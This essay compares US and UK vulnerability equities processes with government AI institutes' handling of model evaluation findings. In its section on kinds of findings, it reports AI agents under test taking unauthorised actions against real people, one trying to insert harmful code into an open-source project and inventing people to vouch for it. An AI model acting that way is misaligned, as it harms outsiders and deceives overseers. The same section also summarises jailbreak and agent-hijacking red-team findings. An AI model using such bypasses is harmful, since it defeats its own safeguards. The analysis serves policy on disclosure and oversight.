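# Vulnerability equities processes as a precedent for states withholding AI evaluation findings

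## What governments withhold and what AI evaluators find

A vulnerability equities process is a government's procedure for deciding what to do with a security flaw that its agencies have found in widely used software. Officials can tell the software's maker so that it can fix the flaw, or they can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, policing or military operations. The United States published an outline of its process in 2017, and Britain did so in 2018. Both governments now also run institutes that test advanced AI models. Officials at these institutes learn things that other governments want to know, and they must also decide whom to tell.

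Governments find it hard to decide whether to disclose or withhold a software flaw because their friends and enemies use the same software. Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency discovers that a popular office router mishandles messages of a certain length, so that anyone who sends one can take control of the router and read the traffic passing through it. The mistake in the router's code is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit, and the program the analyst writes to take control is an exploit. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it and nobody has published it, because the manufacturer has had zero days to repair it with a patch.

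The same router might be used in a hospital in the analyst's own country, a ministry of an allied country, and the office of an arms smuggler whom the agency wants to watch. The manufacturer ships one patch to everybody, so the agency cannot protect the hospital and the ministry while leaving the smuggler exposed. If it discloses the flaw, it loses its means of watching the smuggler. If it retains the flaw, or keeps it secret for government use (the US term is "restrict"), the hospital and the ministry remain vulnerable to any criminal or foreign service that finds it.

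In American usage, an equity is an agency's stake in that choice. The agency watching the smuggler has one, and so does the department that looks after hospitals. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, sorted these stakes into four groups in a November 2017 statement, reprinted by Sauter in *Document* (2017): defence; intelligence and law enforcement; commerce; and international partnerships. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, instead uses "equity" to mean the vulnerability itself, according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office that oversees British surveillance powers.

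The U.S. and British governments both say they prefer to disclose flaws. The U.S. charter for the process commits the government to disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw, and IPCO describes a British test of "clear and overriding national security benefit". Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the default in both countries had always been public safety and cybersecurity. Neither country promises to disclose everything. GCHQ (2018) wrote that it does not, and Joyce thought a rule of immediate disclosure would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament" and said he knew of no nation that had adopted one. These are the governments' own descriptions, and outsiders can infer little from a default about how often officials depart from it.

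IPCO acknowledges that a flaw can harm allied systems as well as British ones, and Joyce listed international partnerships as a separate group of considerations. But in both countries, national officials weigh allies' interests on their behalf. An allied ministry with a vulnerable router has no vote and would not normally know about the decision.

### AI institutes and how they get access

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, mainly to see whether they could help people cause serious harm, such as by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, has tested leading models since November 2023. It tests them before and after release and shares its findings with the developers and the British government.

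The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader.

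Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with the companies. CAISI's first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024. Both continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's announcement of those agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators can learn little about what a model knows if it refuses every dangerous question.

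Developers can give government testers extensive access. OpenAI, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), described giving AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep attacking. Anthropic, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), reported that it let both institutes see the scores its filters assigned to each attempt, which lets a tester see immediately whether an attack is getting closer to succeeding.

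A company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to AISI, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted that AISI had been allowed to test the model's predecessor, even though only selected US organisations could use that version. Kelly, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026), covered reports from later that month that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI either. On its face, this is a company withholding a model from a government, which differs from one government withholding a finding from another. But a state that loses its own access relies more on what its partners choose to pass on.

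### Five kinds of finding

An evaluation finding is anything an AI institute learns by testing a model. It is useful to distinguish five kinds because the effects of sharing them differ so much.

The first is a capability level, meaning what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks. In 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had done, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. That July AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download it), and judged that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. AISI publishes many results like these, and in December 2025 it gathered two years of them into its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A capability level is useful to another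 government as a warning to prepare for what attackers may soon be able to do, but there is nothing to patch because it is not a defect.

Weaknesses in safeguards are much closer to the router example. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past them, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. Between May and August 2025, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of such weaknesses. Testers got past Anthropic's filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. The attack would have let an intruder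 control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have suggested handling jailbreaks the way the software industry handles bugs, with rewards for people who report them. The comparison is imperfect, because AI systems can be harder to patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in earlier work on machine learning that patches for such systems often fix only part of the problem, and are expensive or reduce performance. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. After government testers built a universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards, because patching that single attack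 would not have stopped similar ones.

Evaluators sometimes find that a model behaves harmfully without anyone misusing it. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were turned off. Ticong counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source program and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. AISI published these findings even though they embarrassed both AISI and Anthropic.

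Test methods and materials are a fourth kind, which concerns the examiner more than the model. An institute learns which questions separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, and those questions lose their value if they leak, since a developer might train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. Scale's head of policy stressed that models must never have seen the questions before. Whole frameworks can also go unreleased. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

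The last category is flaws that a model discovers in other people's software. An institute that wants to measure how well a model finds bugs may test it on real programs, and the model may find a working zero-day in a browser or an operating system. Two published cases come close to this. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent itself, and in July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. In both cases, the party at risk was already involved. If a model found a flaw in the browser of a company that wasn't involved, the institute would hold the kind of secret that equities processes exist to handle.

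### Who could receive a finding, and reasons for not sharing it

A government can share a finding with the product's maker, a partner state, or the public. A partner state is one that has a sharing agreement with another state's AI institute or relies on that institute's work. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research. AISI added an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

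A government can withhold a finding from some recipients while sharing it with others. CAISI told OpenAI about the ChatGPT Agent flaws in July 2025, and the public learned of them in September, after they were fixed. Few people would call that objectionable secrecy. The US vulnerability equities charter allows the reverse, since officials who keep a software flaw from its maker may still share it with "potentially other partners". So when CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026, that alone did not show whether it was still sharing them with the UK government.

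When a government tells a software maker about a vulnerability, it also protects its allies, because the patch reaches their machines. The same is true of a jailbreak if the model runs on the developer's own servers. But telling a developer how capable its model is does not protect allies. OpenAI or Anthropic may know precisely how good its model is at breaking into networks, but that does not make the German or Australian government any better prepared.

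An institute might also not share a finding for any of several reasons, and outsiders see only that nothing was shared. One reason is strategic advantage, where a government keeps a finding secret because it gains from others not having it. Governments retain zero-days for this reason, and they could conceivably withhold AI findings for it too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, and a government might well prefer to know more about these subjects than other countries do.

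Classification rules apply without any such calculation. CAISI's public remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. A result based on classified information is also classified until someone with authority decides otherwise, even if nobody would object to an ally seeing it.

Contracts with developers can also be a reason to withhold findings. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits non-public tools and details of safeguards for the success of its tests. A company that shares the design of its filters expects the institute to keep it confidential, and it is hard to report how to defeat the filters without describing them.

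The remaining reason for withholding findings is that some are dangerous to publish. For example, anyone who reads a universal jailbreak can use it. The trade association techUK (2024) summarised AISI's early policy as publishing selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security material. Those restrictions are broad enough to cover nearly every reason for withholding findings.

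How far each reason reaches depends on the recipient.

| Reason for not sharing | The maker | A partner state | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Withhold if a repair would end the advantage | Share with a close ally, or withhold if the ally is also a competitor | Withhold |
| Classification rules | Share only with staff who hold a clearance | Share where a security agreement permits it | Withhold until officials declassify it |
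| Contract with the developer | Share freely | Share if the developer agrees | Share if the developer agrees |
| Danger of the information | Share, since the maker needs it for the repair | Share with people who can store it safely | Publish a summary without the working details |

Only the first row resembles the choice about the router. A missing report could equally be delayed by a security clearance or the need for a company's consent, and the partner state that did not receive it may be unable to find out the reason. The question is therefore whether the history of software flaws is a sound guide to whether governments withhold AI findings from partner states, for which of these reasons, and what they could promise one another to limit the withholding.

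## How the US process decides whether to disclose a software flaw

The US government calls its procedure the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It grew out of a cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008, and a follow-up plan for using offensive hacking to defend American systems. Some of the pressure for it came from hackers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Michael Daniel and Jason Healey of Columbia University write in *After the Flood* (2026) that these hackers thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's maker. The first written policy took effect on 16 February 2010, and the government kept its existence secret for four years.

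The secrecy ended because of Heartbleed, a flaw in a code library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Researchers discovered it in 2014, two years after it entered the code, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least that long. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, which was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" them.

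The denial did not mention that the agencies had failed to follow the policy between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the outlet that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that its reviews did not reach the White House's National Security Council as they should have. Nobody outside the government could have known this. A review group that Obama appointed recommended an interagency review of zero-days, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws*, although the government was already supposed to have one.

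A lawsuit forced the government to release the 2010 document in 2016. The Trump administration published a revised charter on 15 November 2017, after the government had lost control of classified hacking tools and others had used them in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). The revised charter gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, whereas the old one emphasised the government's own interests.

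The 2017 charter still appears to be in force in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In April 2026 the U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* and its accompanying provisions still defined the VEP by reference to the 2017 charter "or any successor document". In September Daniel and Healey described the VEP as the current American process and argued that it must change because AI will soon lead to the discovery of many more flaws. Neither source rules out a classified successor. Intelligence agencies must tell Congress's intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they choose which flaws to submit, but need not tell the public.

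### From discovery to decision

Suppose the analyst who found the flaw in the office router works for the NSA. Her agency must first establish whether the flaw qualifies for review. Under the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a flaw enters the process if it is a zero-day that the government has found since the first policy took effect in February 2010. Agencies may also submit zero-days found before then. The rules cover commercial and open-source software, industrial control systems and the government's own products, and they bind contractors as well as officials.

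The review excludes weaknesses such as a router that its owner has configured badly or a device that has no security features by design. It also excludes flaws found through security research or the response to an attack if officials intend to disclose them quickly, which is sensible because a debate would only delay the patch.

The router flaw qualifies, so the NSA sends the VEP's secretariat a description of it, the names of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or retain. It must do this "as soon as is practicable", but the charter sets no number of days, and the later deadlines start only once the secretariat acknowledges the submission. An agency that delays its submission therefore keeps the flaw secret without anyone having decided to.

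Within one business day of acknowledging the submission, the secretariat notifies the contact person at every participating agency. Any agency that claims an equity then has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If the Commerce Department objects to the NSA keeping the router flaw secret, NSA specialists must discuss it with Commerce and the secretariat within seven business days. If they still disagree, they draw up options for the Equities Review Board.

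The board is a committee of senior officials that meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. When the agencies already agree, the board ratifies their recommendation. Otherwise it tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it cannot. The charter does not specify what majority a vote requires.

An agency with an equity then has five business days to appeal the result to the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating security policy. The charter sets no deadline for resolving the appeal, and until it is resolved the maker isn't told about the flaw, whichever way the board voted. This slightly favours secrecy, because an agency that wants to keep using a flaw can delay its disclosure by appealing.

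If the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it tells the software's maker, "when possible" within seven business days. It may ask another agency to do this, which could help an intelligence service hide its interest in a product. It must then follow up on the repair. If the maker refuses to fix the flaw or is too slow, the government may take other steps to reduce the risk.

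A disputed flaw could take about two months to reach the software's maker, even if nobody appeals or misses a deadline. Notice, responses and talks can take 13 business days, the wait for the board can take up to a month, and the window for appeals and the release can take another 12 business days. The process is faster when the agencies agree.

The board reconsiders each retained flaw every year until the government discloses it, the public learns of it, or something else removes the danger. When Joyce presented the charter at the Aspen Institute, he said the board revisits retained flaws every six months, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*. The board may do so in practice, but the charter requires only an annual review. These reviews sometimes change the outcome. Of the 39 flaws that the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023, ten were reconsiderations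 from earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*.

Criminals may find the same flaw long before the year is up, so an agency that discovers someone exploiting a retained flaw must report it immediately, and the agencies must reopen the discussion by the next business day. Joyce thought it "highly, highly likely" that the government would disclose the flaw then. But the rule only helps if an American agency notices the attack, and agencies may be slower to notice attacks on foreign networks.

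### The board's members and its secretariat

Ten departments and agencies have permanent seats on the board. They are the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce (the parent of CAISI) and Defense, along with the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House's budget office.

These members are hard to sort into attackers and defenders. The Defense Department's seat covers US Cyber Command, which carries out military hacking, and both halves of the NSA, one that intercepts communications and one that protects American systems. The Justice Department represents the FBI, which investigates cybercrime but also hacks into suspects' computers. Some of the argument between offence and defence presumably takes place inside these departments, before their representatives reach the board.

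The federal health department is not a permanent member, although the router in our example is in a hospital. Agencies that are not permanent members may join a discussion if they show that they are responsible for a flaw or have an equity in it. But the secretariat notifies only the agencies that already participate, and the others can hardly claim an equity in a flaw they haven't heard of. Companies, consumer groups and foreign governments have no seats.

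The NSA serves as the secretariat. It circulates the notices, keeps the records and writes the annual report. Critics can fairly object that this puts an interested party in charge of the paperwork, since the NSA also finds flaws, exploits them and argues about them before the board. When any agency finds a flaw in NSA-approved cryptography or in government-made equipment certified by the NSA, the NSA takes over the case and makes the submission.

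The charter requires the secretariat to be neutral and independent, but places it under the Secretary of Defense, who is already in charge of the NSA. A better safeguard is that a White House official directs the whole process and may give the secretariat's job to another agency if that agency's head agrees. There is also a practical argument for choosing the NSA, because in the early years it was the only agency that reviewed the software flaws it knew about. Serving as secretariat doesn't give the NSA an extra vote, so any influence would come through smaller things, such as how promptly it acknowledges a submission or how much it records beyond the required minimum of who submitted a flaw, what the board decided and when, and whether the board must review the flaw again.

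### Options between disclosure and secrecy

The board has options between telling the router's maker everything and telling nobody. The U.S. Government's charter lists several, which officials can apply separately or together.

Officials can give selected organisations advice that reduces the risk without describing the flaw, such as telling hospitals to turn off remote administration on their routers. This takes little effort, but keeping the flaw secret limits how useful the advice can be. Precise advice will show an attentive attacker which feature to examine, while busy administrators may ignore advice that is vague.

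Officials can also restrict the government's own use of the flaw, perhaps by allowing it against the arms smuggler but not for wider surveillance. That lowers the chance that a victim notices the attack and works out how it happened, but it does not protect a hospital from a criminal who finds the flaw independently. Officials can instead inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase that, as Zero Day points out, the charter does not explain. Presumably this would let the maker fix the flaw without learning that the government had found it.

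Finally, officials can tell American and allied government bodies about the flaw at a classified level. The United States could warn the allied ministry about its routers without telling the manufacturer, and go on watching the smuggler. This is much better for the ally than silence, but not as good as a patch. The ministry can replace its own routers, but it cannot tell the country's hospitals and small businesses why they should replace theirs. The ally's own spies could also use the flaw, which gives the ally a reason to keep it secret too.

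Whatever the board decides, the agency that submitted a flaw must discuss with the other members how to reduce the risk, and these discussions may include people outside the US government. But the charter does not oblige anyone to warn an ally. Officials "can" consider doing so, and the records that the secretariat must keep need not show whether they considered it.

### What the board weighs

Annex B of the charter lists questions for the board to consider, sorted into the four groups that Joyce described. Most of the defensive questions concern how widely people use the product and how much they depend on it, what access an attacker would need, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and how much harm they could do with it. Others concern whether disclosure would help, since the maker might not produce a good patch, or users might not install it. The board is also supposed to consider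 that a patch can make users less safe until they install it, because attackers can compare the repaired code with the old code, work out what the mistake was, and attack everyone who has not yet updated.

The questions about operations cover how valuable the flaw is for collecting intelligence or evidence or for military action, whether agencies could get the same results another way, and whether disclosure would expose their sources and methods. Officials must also consider one question about commerce and one about international partnerships, which cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would be affected if it became known that the United States knew about the flaw.

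This wording matters for the allied ministry. The annex directs officials to consider US government systems, American businesses and consumers when they judge whether enough people would install a patch to make disclosure worthwhile. Under international partnerships, they consider how other governments would react to learning that Washington knew of the flaw. An official could answer all these questions conscientiously without estimating how many allied offices use the router or what an attack would do to them. The question about international relations could even favour secrecy, because disclosure might prompt an ally to ask how long Washington had known about the flaw and against whom it had used it.

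The board may still consider harm to allies. The list in Annex B covers core considerations and is not exhaustive, so members may raise others. Its questions about how widely people use a product are not limited to the United States. The State Department has a seat and could speak up for an ally. The charter's goals also include protecting core internet infrastructure, which other countries share. But Annex B does not specifically instruct officials to count foreign victims, and the public cannot tell whether they do so anyway.

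In many cases this makes little difference. If the router is as common in Ohio as in Bavaria, the board may disclose the flaw because of the danger to Americans alone, and the patch will then reach both places. Allies are more exposed when a product is common in their countries and rare in the United States. The defensive case for disclosure then looks weak by the annex's criteria, and the intelligence case for withholding the flaw may look strong because foreign targets also use the product.

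The board would struggle to count foreign victims even if it wanted to. The charter calls for "repeatable techniques" that account for how common a product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is, but only "to the extent possible and practical". Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. Microsoft may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or cash machines. If the maker cannot count these indirect uses, American officials are unlikely to have good figures for hospitals abroad.

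### The critics and the officials' replies

The most persistent complaint about the VEP is that it rests on executive policy. In the Open Technology Institute's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), Andi Wilson welcomed the publication of the charter but warned that the current administration or the next could undo it "with the stroke of a pen". She wanted Congress to pass the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law. Joyce replied that the charter already filled the gaps that worried the bill's sponsors, and FCW found many of the bill's provisions in the charter.

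Joyce had a point about the content, but not about how long it would last. Congress has since required reports on the process but left the process to the president. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration could easily reverse the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless they had a reason to disclose it. Alexei Bulazel, the National Security Council's senior director for cyber, has said that the administration wants to work at "destigmatizing and normalizing" offensive cyber operations, according to The Record's *NSC official*. He was not talking about the VEP, but officials who value hacking more highly could keep more flaws secret without changing the charter. A law that copied the charter's questions would not prevent this, because the charter does not set how much weight each answer should carry.

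Critics also object to the exceptions. Agencies may leave "specific, limited categories" of flaws out of the review because of sensitive operations or agreements with partners, and the details are in a classified annex. An agency lists these flaws itself and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. Zero Day describes flaws as exempt if agencies buy them under non-disclosure agreements or receive them from foreign governments under a memorandum. But the wording in the public text is only that such flaws "may be excluded".

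There is a reasonable defence of exempting flaws bought under confidentiality agreements from the review. A broker who hopes to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on confidentiality, and an agency that broke its promises would soon have nobody to buy from. But the agency also chooses which contracts to sign. If an agency that wants to use a flaw can keep it out of the review by agreeing to a seller's terms, it has some control over whether anyone else can argue for disclosure.

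Another objection is that nobody outside the government takes part. When the 2010 document came out, civil liberties groups complained that it provided for no public representative and no independent oversight. Joyce answered in 2017, in a passage Sauter reprinted, that departments with protective missions and broader interests had seats, and that the government would publish annual figures. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, later told Zero Day that the public still did not know how many decisions were unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvoted the defensive ones, or how many final decisions followed an appeal. Those numbers would be a fair test of Joyce's answer, because if Commerce and State regularly lose votes, their seats protect the public less than he suggested. The government should be able to supply at least some of them, since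 the charter requires the secretariat to keep records of contested decisions.

Michelle Richardson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, considered the charter a thoughtful attempt to balance offence and defence, but she was concerned that it covered so little of the problem. She told FCW that the VEP is one step between finding a flaw and hacking someone with it, and that the government must explain how it will keep its exploits safe, whether it holds two or two thousand. Joyce agreed that agencies should guard retained flaws as carefully as the armed forces guard conventional weapons. The charter's public text contains only a general duty to safeguard flaws that others have found and shared with the government. It sets no comparable security standard for those the government finds and decides to keep.

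## The British process, outside oversight and the published counts

If an analyst at GCHQ found the router flaw, fewer departments would have a guaranteed say in how to handle it than in the United States. GCHQ runs Britain's Equities Process on behalf of the whole government, whereas ten departments and agencies have permanent seats on the American board. GCHQ first published the process on 29 November 2018 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the public and businesses defend their systems.

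IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes three bodies that handle the cases. The Equities Technical Panel consists of specialists from across the intelligence agencies. The Equity Board adds representatives of other departments "as required", and a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs it. The Equities Oversight Committee, under the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process is working and may consider decisions the board refers to it. In exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary.

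Network defenders chair both upper levels of the British process, a larger role than the American charter gives them. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and its chief executive reports to the same director as the analysts who want to use the flaw. An NCSC official who wants to protect hospitals is therefore arguing with colleagues, and the final appeal goes to their shared superior or to the minister responsible for GCHQ.

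Officials disclose flaws by default. Before making an exception, they consider what intelligence the flaw could provide, how much damage it could do if someone else found it, and whether that danger can be reduced without disclosure. IPCO says a retained flaw might, for example, help prevent terrorist attacks or identify people who sexually exploit children. GCHQ must review a decision to retain a flaw within twelve months, about as often as the American charter requires.

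The British process exempts flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, on the reasoning that nobody would write a patch. It also exempts flaws that a partner country put through a similar review before sharing them with Britain.

The partner exemption saves work, but it could let both governments follow their published rules without either weighing the danger to British patients. If the NSA keeps the router flaw after an American review and then shares it with GCHQ, GCHQ may treat the matter as settled, even though the American board had no specific instruction to consider British hospitals. The NCSC might well object in such a case, but outsiders cannot tell whether it ever has.

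The best-known British disclosure is BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of an older Windows computer remotely. The NCSC reported it to Microsoft in 2019. Microsoft thought it serious enough to patch even Windows XP, which it no longer supported, so the reasoning behind the first exemption does not always hold.

Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, offered three explanations for GCHQ's disclosure of the flaw. GCHQ might have found the flaw and disclosed it straight away, used it for spying until it suspected that an adversary had it too, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thought all three would reflect well on GCHQ but would point to very different policies. The first suggests that GCHQ will give up even a very powerful flaw to protect the public, and the second that it keeps such flaws for as long as it believes nobody else has them.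 If the third is right, there may have been little to decide, because an adversary already had the flaw. Weaver urged GCHQ to say which explanation was right, arguing that this would tell an adversary nothing new.

### What the Commissioner checks

Britain's main check on this secrecy is oversight by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads IPCO and oversees about 600 public bodies. GCHQ's director asked the Commissioner to oversee the Equities Process in 2018, and for four years the oversight was based on that request.

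Since 8 December 2022, the Home Office's *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* have required the Commissioner to keep the equities process under review, "including by way of audit, inspection and investigation". A minister told the House of Lords that the change formalised existing work and did not expand the Commissioner's remit, according to the debate published by Parallel Parliament (2022). GCHQ can therefore no longer end the inspections by withdrawing its invitation.

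The Commissioner can also compel public bodies to hand over documents. This power mattered in a dispute over a different subject, which IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) recounts. The Foreign Office refused to show inspectors certain assessments behind its authorisations for intelligence operations, and the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal in July 2024. After the Commissioner made a formal demand, a new Foreign Secretary released the papers that September.

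IPCO inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 to study the Equities Process and also watched a meeting of the Equity Board. They saw careful decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned whether GCHQ was assessing "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time". This may be the most important criticism that anyone with access to the British records has made in public. A board can reasonably conclude that the danger from one router flaw is small. But if it reasonably reaches the same conclusion about flaws in thirty other products, the chance that a criminal finds at least one of them may be large.

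IPCO also wanted the Foreign Secretary to have a better view of the process, and expected GCHQ to start sending the minister an annual report on it. In 2020 IPCO told GCHQ to improve its records, and GCHQ had done so by the following year. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2021* found the decisions "rational" and "evidence-based", with records full enough for someone to review the decisions later.

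An inspection in January 2022, more than three years after Britain published the process, was again favourable but raised a question about which flaws the process covered. GCHQ runs it for the whole government, but other public bodies also discover or buy flaws. In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*, IPCO asked GCHQ to explain how it makes sure that the process considers those flaws too.

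The public learns of these findings late. According to its *Annual Reports* page, IPCO published the 2022 report in March 2024, more than two years after the inspection it describes. The report for 2024, published in December 2025, lists the Equities Process among duties the Commissioner has taken on without extra money. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, and IPCO warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or shallower inspections. IPCO has also stopped giving each agency its own chapter. The chapter on inspections now covers only the most significant compliance matters and has no heading for the Equities Process. The missing heading could mean only that inspectors found nothing seriously wrong, but it makes the process harder to follow from year to year.

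IPCO checks whether GCHQ's decisions are reasoned, supported by evidence and properly recorded. An inspector can confirm that GCHQ wrote a careful case for keeping the router flaw without agreeing that hospitals should bear the risk. The passages on the Equities Process in IPCO's reports for 2019, 2021 and 2022 do not include the number of flaws disclosed or retained.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee hears about some individual cases. In late 2022 GCHQ wrote to the committee about an investigation. According to the committee's account, quoted by The Record, GCHQ had concluded that "as per its equities process, it had no option but to" act on an unacceptable cybersecurity risk. Censors removed the cause, the effect and the action from the published text. The passage shows that the process can lead to a decision important enough for GCHQ to report to Parliament, but not whether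 GCHQ decided to disclose a flaw.

### Reports to Congress

The U.S. process has no equivalent of the Commissioner and relies mainly on reporting. The 2017 charter requires the NSA, as secretariat, to write an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, but lets officials decide whether to send it to Congress. Congress removed that discretion in December 2019 with a law now codified at 50 U.S.C. § 3316a.

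Under this law, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report at least once a year. It must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, the number of those the government disclosed, and the number that agencies excluded from review, sorted by category. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. In March 2022, Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix.

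Committee members can therefore subtract disclosures from submissions to estimate roughly how many new flaws the government kept that year. But the law does not require the director to report how many flaws the government holds in total, how dangerous they are or how the board voted. Senator Wyden's office told Zero Day that the classified reports do not give the committees enough information for proper oversight.

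British and American oversight have roughly complementary strengths. A British inspector can read the file on a particular flaw and question the people who decided to keep it, but the public gets only a few paragraphs of assessment. American legislators receive totals but don't necessarily see any files, and the public receives a number. Neither arrangement requires anyone to report how the retained flaws might harm allies.

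### What the published numbers can show

The NSA gave the first well-known American figure in 2015, when it announced that it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them, as well as flaws it kept for national security reasons, so it deliberately kept less than 9 per cent.

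The NSA's wording also limited what the figure showed. The figure covered only one agency and only products made or used in the United States, which left out software common in an allied country but absent from America. As Reuters pointed out at the time, the NSA also did not say when it disclosed the flaws. It could have used a flaw for years, told the maker once it was no longer useful, and still counted it among the 91 per cent.

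Jason Healey tried to estimate the number that the NSA had left out. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016), he concluded from public statements, leaks and other open evidence that the government probably held dozens of zero-days and added perhaps fewer than ten a year. Many experts had assumed it held hundreds or thousands. Healey's estimate is more careful, but he had no access to the stockpile, and the few people who can supply evidence about its size include officials who would like the public to think it is small.

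The first official annual count appeared in early 2025, when Senator Wyden published the one-page appendix showing 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence could not report how many of those flaws had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information, even though the charter requires the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up on the repair. Either nobody compiles the results of these follow-ups, or some agencies do not follow up.

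Ten of the 39 were flaws the government had earlier decided to keep, but the appendix does not show why it changed its mind or how long it had kept each one. Katie Moussouris pointed out to Zero Day that at every earlier review of a flaw, officials must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using it.

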